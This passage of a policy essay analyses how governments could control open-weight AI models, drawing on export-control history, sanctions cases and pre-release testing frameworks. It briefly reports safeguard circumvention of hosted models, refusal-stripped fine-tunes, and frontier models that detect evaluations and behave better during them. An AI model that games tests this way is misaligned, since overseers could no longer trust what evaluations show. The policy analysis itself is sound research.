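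Weak and unwilling states are a separate difficulty. Take again the 100 independent actors who each have a 5 percent chance of publishing a dangerous model, which makes publication 99 percent likely. Suppose that national laws cut each person's chance to 0.5 percent. If every country had such a law, the overall chance would fall to 39 percent. But 14 percent of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have reported no law. If 14 of the 100 people lived in countries like these and kept their original 5 percent chance, the overall chance would be 68 percent:

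1 − 0.995⁸⁶ × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.68

So laws in most countries would help a good deal, but the remaining gap would cancel about half the benefit. All the numbers except the 14 percent are invented. Capable developers are probably rarer in countries with weak administrations, but some might move there, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber feared mining companies would.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to use their influence to bring nearly all other states into an agreement, offering access to chips and threatening sanctions. This is plausible for a government that wants data centres. Money and technical help would do more good than sanctions if a government simply lacks trained investigators, and the OPCW already gives states such help in drafting their laws. As a last resort, MIRI's draft allows members to sabotage or bomb facilities working towards superintelligence, including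 those in countries outside the treaty. Such measures would be unreasonable against one student with a rented machine, and the draft permits only necessary and proportionate ones.

Governments could try to close these gaps by monitoring more people. MIRI's draft already provides for interviews with AI researchers and checks on where they work, and the version on the website adds checks on their whereabouts. Scher and colleagues defend such monitoring by arguing that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously than monitoring would, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They also hope to limit monitoring to a small group, since the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers.

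That answer is reasonable for the people who build frontier models, at least for readers who share MIRI's view of the danger, but it does not extend to people who modify existing models. Scher and colleagues counted 8 million Hugging Face users in April 2025, and any of them with some skill and a rented machine could do what the student did. To catch such a run before publication, a state would have to monitor ordinary computing on a scale that Scher and colleagues reject. They write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

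## Why export controls exempt published software

Governments have dealt before with software that one person can write and anyone can copy. They coordinate their export controls on it mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, which covers weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The arrangement is a political understanding rather than a treaty. Its 42 participating states, which include the United States and Russia but not China, agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods, software and technology, and each decides under its own law what needs an export licence.

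### The public-domain exemption

Wassenaar's control lists include a *General Software Note*, which exempts ordinary retail software that anyone can buy and install. It also exempts software "in the public domain", which means software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright lawyers use "public domain" more narrowly, for works that nobody owns. Under Wassenaar's definition, a program can qualify even if its author keeps the copyright. An open-weight model would normally qualify too, as long as its licence lets people pass the weights on.

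Encryption software qualifies for the public-domain exemption but not the retail exemption. A company may therefore need a licence to sell an encryption program abroad, even though a volunteer who gives away an equivalent program does not need one.

States have copied the exemption into their own rules. Global Affairs Canada lists it alongside exemptions for basic scientific research and for the minimum information a patent application requires, and the Australian Government (2021) also pairs it with basic research. States have applied the exemption less uniformly. The GNU Project, which develops free software, collected reports after the participating states revised their encryption controls in December 1998. Finnish officials said that nothing would change for public-domain software. Denmark's commerce ministry had reportedly told an administrator to stop offering an encryption program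 for download, and Australia had reportedly altered the definition to keep free encryption software under control. These reports are old and partly second-hand, but they show how much a state could vary a rule it had accepted. The United States went further and required licences for published encryption software throughout the 1990s.

### The encryption dispute

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Copies appeared on internet discussion boards and soon spread abroad. American law then classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. They closed the investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why, so no court ruled on whether he had exported PGP.

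The controls did not cover printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe rebuilt a newer version by scanning thousands of printed pages.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had written. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protected it as speech. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse,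 no firm deadline, and no court to check their decisions.

The majority stressed that it was not treating all software as speech, and it did not rule on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges. After the government relaxed the rules, the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court without a new decision. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

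Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department, which had by then taken over encryption export controls, allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In April 2000 the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may still regulate what code does when a computer runs it if the regulation serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the export rules met that test. It returned the case to the trial court because the rules had changed.

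Under the new rules, which took effect in January 2000, anyone could publish encryption source code without a licence or a review. The publisher only had to send the government the code, or its internet address, by the time of posting. In 2021 the government dropped this notice requirement for programs that use standard encryption. The courts had put some pressure on the government, and so had American software companies, which had complained for years that foreign competitors were selling equally strong products. It is hard to say which mattered more.

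Neither case involved numerical data like a model's weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that the protection does not generally extend to weights, because people use source code to exchange ideas while weights mostly serve as instructions for machines. This fits the Bernstein majority's reasoning, since nobody reads billions of numbers the way a cryptographer reads a program. Some researchers publish weights for others to study, and a court might treat such a release differently. Even then, the government would have some room under the Junger decision to regulate what the model can do.

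### American controls on closed weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first export control on AI weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered weights that companies abroad had produced with advanced chips subject to American controls, according to the National Law Review.

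Published weights were exempt however much computing was used to train them. Closed models less capable than the best published model therefore needed no licence either, since an adversary would have no reason to steal something worse than what it could download for free. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones.

The other exemption covered models made by retraining published weights, provided the added training used no more than 10²⁵ FLOP or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. The fine-tuning run by the hypothetical student in Brazil would use about 1/240,000 of the 10²⁵ FLOP limit. Even someone who kept such a model private and sold it abroad would have needed no licence.

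The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, but had not repealed it months later. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not taken the steps needed for repeal. In February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a final rule for review, apparently to rescind parts of the framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

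### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls very differently, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic ran both models on servers under its control and had not published their weights, so the "export" was letting a foreign person use them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

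Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern. The department later lifted the controls, and customers began to regain access on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

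The order cut off American customers whom the government had not meant to affect. But a letter to one company, Anthropic, was enough to make two models unavailable everywhere for nearly three weeks, and Anthropic could restore them afterwards. If Anthropic had published the weights on the day it launched the models, the letter, which arrived three days later, could not have made them unavailable.

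### China's draft of October 2026

In July 2026 both the American and Chinese governments seemed ready to restrict open-weight models. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that American officials were threatening to sanction Chinese companies for allegedly copying American models, and that Beijing was considering export controls. Uren suspected that the steady supply of capable open-weight models was ending.

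The Chinese proposal turned out milder than that. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. A large model would be restricted if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. Other conditions concern the training data.

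In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that technology that is already public, for example through open-source releases or academic papers, would fall outside the controls. A company publishing a listed technology for the first time would need a licence, but the government would grant it automatically, more or less as soon as the company reported the release.

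*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) applies the draft to particular models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights. The open releases of the first two would be exempt because they are already public, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and would not be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights but ranks among the top ten. It would also be exempt because DeepSeek has published it in full.

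The draft treats hosted models the opposite way from the American order of June. Foreigners could keep using a restricted Chinese model through an app or over the internet, because the technology would stay in China.

| Measure | Weights already published | First publication of weights | Foreign access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025, unenforced | Exempt | No licence needed | Not controlled |
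| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Licence needed for every foreign user |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Exempt | Automatic licence if the technology is listed | Not an export |

Public comments closed on 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, exporters must register before they export anything on the proposed list and judge for themselves whether their technology is on it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that the two companies had registered and could publish their models and license them abroad.

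Registration is routine for a company like DeepSeek, but it is harder to see how it would work for a hobbyist in Chengdu who fine-tunes Kimi K3 and uploads the result. The modified copy still has more than 2 trillion weights, so it could count as a restricted model however little the hobbyist changed. It could also count as technology that is already public. The ministry's explanation does not make clear which applies, though the answer would seldom matter with automatic licences.

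The exemption for public technology would matter for technology on the banned list, which includes AI-driven methods for generating and mutating malicious code. The spokesperson said such technology could threaten national security and humanity as a whole if non-state actors obtained it. Automatic licences presumably would not help someone who published it, because banned technology cannot be licensed. But once the files are online, the exemption might cover everyone who passes them on. Wassenaar's definition has the same weakness, because it does not distinguish lawful releases from unlawful ones.

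### A principle or a practical limit

Some people think the exemption reflects a principle that governments should leave public knowledge alone. The Canadian and Australian lists support this view by placing the exemption next to basic research. So do the encryption cases, in which judges objected to a system that made a student and a professor ask permission to publish their work.

Privacy International's *Open-source software* attributes the exemption to the difficulty of control. When governments decide what to put on the dual-use list, they consider whether they can control its export effectively, and with free software they mostly cannot. The treatment of encryption fits this explanation well. A licence requirement for retail encryption falls on a shop or software company, which can refuse a foreign customer, but once a free program is on thousands of computers, nobody can keep others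 from getting a copy.

The American bureau gave another reason in 2025. It wrote that the economic and social benefits of letting people publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". This makes the exemption a policy choice that the government could reverse if models became more dangerous.

These explanations lead to different conclusions about control before publication, when the developer may still hold the only copy. If published software is exempt because it is impossible to control, that reason does not apply to a model that nobody has published yet. Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP largely alone, and officials had no reason to know about it before its release. But only a few organisations train frontier base models, and they are easy to find, so a government could require a licence or testing before release, when refusing permission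 would still have some effect.

If the exemption protects publication itself, early control is more objectionable because it stops people from publishing at all. It could still be lawful, even in the United States. The Bernstein majority criticised a licensing system that lacked clear standards, deadlines and judicial review, and a government could design one that has all three. In a similar European dispute in 2012, the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending a journal a paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence within days. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, rejecting the argument that the exemptions for basic research and public-domain information covered the paper. An appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving open whether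 the exemptions applied.

Export licences also work poorly for open weights. Anything published online is available in every country at once, so limiting exports means limiting publication. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban on open models, but maintains that their developers should still have duties to reduce risk.

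None of these controls would work well on people who modify models, because officials will usually learn of a modified model only when it appears online, and by then it may already qualify for the exemption.

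## Penalties against maintainers and hosts

Export controls exempt most published software, but governments and companies can still freeze assets, prosecute programmers, sue a project or order a website to remove files. Each of these is a sanction, a penalty meant to change what people do. A sanction works only if the authority can identify and reach a target that has something to lose, such as money, freedom, a job or an online account. The loss, or the fear of it, must also change the conduct that the authority wants to stop.

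With software, the last condition is the hardest to meet, because punishing a programmer does not delete the program from other people's computers. An American court fined Ooki DAO, for example, but could not keep skilled users away from the DAO's trading code. A penalty may still reduce the number of users, slow development or make copies disappear, and it can do one of these without the others.

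### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain whose transactions anyone can read. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and receives a secret code, which they can later use to withdraw the same sum to a new address. If 1,000 people have paid in, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing which of them made a given withdrawal.

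Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other contributors released the program in 2019. A year later they permanently gave up their power to change the pools, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to alter the pools' code or remove it from the blockchain.

Some people used Tornado Cash lawfully. One used it to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift. But North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions agency, added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. Prosecutors later put the criminal proceeds at more than $1 billion.

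Six users sued the Treasury. They lost in the trial court in August 2023 but won in the Fifth Circuit appeals court in November 2024. The law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Willett (2024) explained in the appeals court's opinion, *Van Loon v. TREA*, that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Because nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, the court held that they were not property. The Treasury argued that its regulations count contracts and services as property, but the court held that these too must be things someone can own. It also observed that the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

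The ruling covered only the unchangeable parts of the program, and the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could list. The ruling would also be hard to apply directly to AI models. It is unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's weights, but a host can delete its copy or refuse a download, which nobody can do with the pools.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). The law firm Paul Hastings writes in *A Whirlwind of Change* that the Treasury argued this ended the case, but the users still wanted a judgment. They got one in April, when the trial court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Although OFAC could not sanction the code, it could still sanction a person, and the DeFi Education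 Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes that Semenov remained on the list.

### What the sanctions changed

While the case was going through the courts, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what the sanctions had done. They collected the deposits and withdrawals in Tornado Cash's ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared the weeks before the announcement with the weeks after it. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The combined fall was 72 percent:

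1 − (307 + 341) ÷ (1,184 + 1,093) ≈ 0.72

The number of new addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to 70. Use was still low at the end of 2023, almost seventeen months after the announcement.

The study has no comparison group, such as a similar mixer that the Treasury left alone. Cryptocurrency markets had slumped earlier in 2022, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. But use dropped sharply right after the announcement, which suggests that the sanctions caused much of the decline. Much of their effect probably came through intermediaries. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transfers involving the listed addresses.

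The mixer kept working for people who continued to use it after the sanctions. Three of its four pools held more money on average after the sanctions than before, although the earlier average includes 2020, when the pools were new. The exception was the pool for deposits of 100 ether, which held most of the money. A smaller pool gives each user less privacy, so people moving large sums may have lost more of it than people moving small ones.

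Brownworth and colleagues also studied builders, the specialized companies that assemble transactions into blocks for the blockchain. The 12 largest made 79 percent of all blocks. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose during the first year of the sanctions. After the trial court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks stopped including these transactions. Titan Builder handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the 12 builders still accepted. Blocks with these transactions paid 15 to 23 percent less in fees, so money does not explain why any builder kept accepting them. Some builders may have objected to censorship on principle, and others may have believed that the sanctions did not apply to them.

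A mixer depends on other people more than an AI model does. Its users need many others to hide among and block builders to process each transaction, while a downloaded model runs just as well if everyone else has stopped using it. The Tornado Cash result is therefore a better guide to models that people use through a host than to models they run on their own machines.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

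Storm lives in the United States, so prosecutors could reach him directly. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, concerning money laundering and sanctions evasion, which together carry up to 40 years. Prosecutors want to retry him on both.

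Judge Katherine Polk Failla has set the retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm has asked her to acquit him, but she had not ruled by late August 2026. His lawyers cite a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. Storm still awaits sentencing on the first charge, whatever happens at the retrial.

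Prosecutors presented the case as one about running a service, not publishing code. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* (2025), Storm and his co-founders paid for the infrastructure, promoted the service, kept it running when they knew criminals were using it, and took more than $12 million in profits. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said merely writing code "without ill-intent" was not a crime. Someone who uploads a modified AI model, earns nothing from it and never learns who downloads it would be much harder to prosecute on this theory.

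Pertsev was within reach of the Dutch authorities, and a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. These cases may well frighten other programmers who work under their own names, though nobody seems to have measured whether they do. The cases did not affect the pools, which neither man can switch off.

### Linux maintainers and the RISC-V move

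Sanctions can also reach maintainers who have done nothing wrong themselves. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior developers, removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from its list of maintainers. His note cited only "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided enough documentation.

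Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change. A few days later the kernel developer James Bottomley passed on lawyers' explanation that the restriction applied to people whose employers were on American sanctions lists or belonged to listed companies. Thousands of people in many countries contribute to Linux, but American law could reach the project through Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman, who live in the United States or work for the US-based Linux Foundation.

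The Russian maintainers lost their official role and the standing that came with it. They kept their copies of the code, and their past contributions stayed in the kernel. The removal may have slowed work on the hardware they maintained, but it gave Russian companies no reason to stop using Linux. Russia's digital ministry responded by proposing a separate Linux community with countries willing to cooperate, which would be a government-backed fork.

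The foundation that manages RISC-V was registered in Delaware, but it moved its headquarters to Switzerland before anyone had penalised it. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic commands that a processor understands, and companies can design chips around it without paying a licence fee. The foundation announced the move in November 2019 and completed it the next year. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world would feel more comfortable with a foundation based outside the United States.

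The move made it harder for the American government to control the standard through the foundation, but American companies and engineers who work on it must still obey American law. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties asked for restrictions on that work. A foundation with a small staff can leave a country, but most of its contributors stay. An AI host with large American customers and investors would find it harder to leave than RISC-V did.

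### Yuzu and its forks

Yuzu was a free program that let people play Nintendo Switch games on an ordinary computer. In February 2024 Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, for helping people get around the encryption on Switch games. Tropic Haze settled in about a week, agreeing to pay $2.4 million, stop work on Yuzu and hand over its website. The same team also closed Citra, a similar program for an older Nintendo console.

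The code was public, so other people could continue developing it. A fork called Suyu appeared within days. The code-hosting service GitLab removed it after a legal complaint, and Suyu's developers moved it to their own server. In May 2024 GitHub took down more than 8,500 copies of Yuzu's code at Nintendo's request. Many were probably unmodified copies rather than active projects. Newer forks, including Citron and Eden, were still releasing updates in 2025.

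The settlement removed the most experienced developers and the best-known place to get the program, so it probably slowed development. A program like Yuzu needs continual fixes as new games come out, so losing its team does lasting damage. An AI model needs much less upkeep, and the published version will work as before even if the person who modified it quits.

### Arrests, seizures and warnings in the booter market

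Tornado Cash, Linux and Yuzu each had a recognisable core team. The people who modify AI models are more like the operators of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Dozens of booters compete, their operators live in different countries, and nobody speaks for all of them. A subscription costs $10 to $20 a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to knock rival gamers offline.

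Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), measured what police action did to this market. They used decoy computers, which booters unknowingly tried to use in attacks, to count attacks each week. They then fitted a statistical model to the counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and seasonal changes. Where attacks fell well below the model's prediction, they looked for an event that might explain it and estimated the size of the drop. For the FBI's operation in December 2018, the model gave a coefficient of −0.393, which converts to a percentage as follows:

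e^(−0.393) − 1 ≈ −0.32, or 32 percent fewer attacks

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32 percent | 10 weeks |
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30 percent | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of the makers of the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40 percent | 8 weeks |
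| Police take down Webstresser, the biggest booter, April 2018 | 21 percent | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24 percent | 3 weeks |

Looking for drops in attacks first and explanations afterwards can make a coincidence look like an effect. Other penalties were followed by no noticeable drop, including the two years in custody that a British court gave the operator of Titanium Stresser in April 2017. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect and that acting against many booters at once has the longest-lasting effect. Police action can also provoke retaliation. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled after Dutch police led the Webstresser operation.

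The best evidence comes from a warning campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew slightly faster than before. The United States provides a rough comparison group, which the other results lack. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, and growth resumed soon after they ended. They probably worked because many customers believed that using a booter was legal. Some people who modify AI models may not know the rules either, and a warning on a download page would cost a host almost nothing.

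Cutting off payments can help too. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite.

Later operations were larger, but their effects lasted no longer. The FBI seized 49 booter addresses in December 2022, taking about half of the working booters offline, and 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and that all of those seized in the second returned, typically within two days. An operator can return this quickly by keeping a spare address ready. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) recorded a booter that was busy at a new address three days after the 2018 seizures, and customers' old passwords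 still worked there.

Customers were slower to return than the sites. The revived booters drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before. Worldwide attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent after the first wave but recovered within about six weeks, and the second wave had almost no effect. The two biggest booters survived both waves, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by security researchers. A seizure can therefore ruin one site's business while the market recovers.

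### LLaMA and Civitai

AI hosts have removed models too, with similar results. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single host could delete the weights.

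Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub. GitHub disabled a project that contained a script for downloading LLaMA's weights, but the BitTorrent copies stayed available. Within weeks, hobbyists had made the model run on laptops and were publishing their own modified versions. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The takedowns had no visible effect on how many people worked with the original model.

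Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, hosted many small add-on files that let a model generate images of a particular person. People often used them to make sexual images without that person's consent. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 such files online, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors.

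Users organised on Discord to save the files. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is about one seventh of the Oxford count, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same files and there may be copies elsewhere. Many of the new pages did not name the person shown, so casual visitors would have had trouble finding them. Nobody has published download counts from before and after the ban, but if visitors behaved like booter customers, most did not follow the files to Hugging Face.

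### Whether to ban dangerous models from hosts

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes using hosts on a much larger scale. He wants the American government to test open models and outlaw only those that fail. Most people download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. A banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies and users would avoid it, as they avoid the market for stolen credit cards.

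The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, raises the common objection that people around the world share published weights within minutes, so a ban would stop law-abiding Americans while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy answers that gun bans improve public safety although some criminals still get guns. The comparison is weak because guns, unlike weights, can't be copied for free. But MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary users, since the Tornado Cash and booter studies found that most of them left when access became harder or riskier.

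How much this helps depends on who does the harm. Suppose 10,000 people casually use a model to make fake sexual images, and a ban stops 85 percent of them. If they all do similar amounts of harm, the ban prevents 85 percent of it. Now suppose ten determined people want to use another model to build a biological weapon, and each has a 2 percent chance of success. If the ban stops one of them, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 18.3 to 16.6 percent:

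before: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.183

after: 1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.166

The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold for any danger that comes from a few committed people.

Hosts would also have to recognise a banned model. They could easily detect an exact copy of a file, but any fine-tuning changes the weights, so the modified file would no longer match. Cloud companies could stop offering a banned model by name, but many customers rent a bare machine and install whatever they like. To find the model there, the companies would have to inspect customers' private work.

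Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 without a cloud company's help, but a cloud ban has no effect on small models that people run at home.

Use could also move abroad. MacCarthy considers this the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online fraud. China has large model hosts, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, so users could easily switch to them if a ban left them out. An agreement between the two governments would close the most convenient routes, but it would not stop people from sharing models over BitTorrent, as they did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

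### Fewer users, slower development or vanished copies

The evidence is strongest that penalties reduce the number of users, and weakest that they make copies disappear.

| Case | Fewer users | Slower development | Vanished copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash sanctions | Yes, for at least 16 months | Not measured | No |
| Removal of Linux maintainers | No sign of it | Possibly, for some hardware | No |
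| Yuzu settlement | Not measured | Probably | Many on GitHub, but forks survived |
| Booter seizures | Yes, usually for weeks | Some operators quit | Most sites returned |
| LLaMA takedowns | No sign of it | No | No |
| Civitai's ban | Probably, but not measured | Not measured | At least 5,000 files reappeared |

The effect on Tornado Cash may have lasted longer than the effect on the booters because the penalties were of different kinds. A seizure happens once, and operators can start rebuilding the next day. The Tornado Cash sanctions stayed in force, so exchanges had a reason to keep blocking it. The British adverts also worked only while they ran. A government that wants to keep a model out of common use would therefore have to keep up pressure on hosts for years, including over each new copy.

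Losing skilled people plausibly slows a project's development, but none of these cases includes a good measurement of the slowdown. A slowdown would also matter less for a finished AI model than for a program that needs constant repair. Penalties of this kind suit harms that grow with the number of casual users, such as fake sexual images, but offer little protection against a model that is dangerous even if only one determined person uses it.

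## Setting duties before a model is published

If a model is dangerous even when only one determined person uses it, governments need to act before anyone can download it. Until then, a single organisation holds the weights, and officials can question it, make it run tests or forbid the release. Because nobody can recall published weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers concentrate on safety measures that take effect before release or still work after it. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

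Under an agreement, each state could promise that no base-model developer in its jurisdiction will publish weights without first meeting certain duties. People who modify the model would not have to sign anything, because the duties would apply before they got the files. The developer would have to consider both how the model behaves at release and what others could turn it into. The rule would also need to require good security, since it fails if the weights leak, as LLaMA's did in 2023.

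### Tests that assume tampering

A company that keeps its model's weights private can test the product its customers will use, with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open-weight model should test what a skilled team could make the model do by retraining it. Even if such teams are rare, one of them can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everybody. Tse and colleagues therefore want stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones.

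OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss before publishing it. It delayed the release, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those people could already use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people have since published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. These versions do not show that the test failed, because OpenAI had also examined deliberately altered versions.

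Few developers do the same. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives no other known case of a frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release without presenting comparable evaluations.

OpenAI's conclusion rested on a comparison with existing models, which researchers call marginal risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over many releases. Suppose a rule lets each new model be 10 percent more useful to attackers than the best one already public. After ten such releases, the best public model would be 2.6 times as useful as at the start, even if every developer had obeyed the rule:

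1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

A fixed limit on what any published model may do would prevent this, but governments would have to agree on the limit. They would also need reliable tests, but Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model may then behave better during the test than afterwards.

### Staged release

A developer can restrict a model's release or make it gradual, instead of publishing everything at once or nothing at all. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits the release or phases it in, for example by starting with vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

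Z.ai tried a gradual release with GLM-5.3 because of concern about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. During that time, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled settings. Z.ai reported that its score on ExploitBench, a test of how well models develop attacks on real flaws, rose from 24.4 for the previous version to 54.4, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

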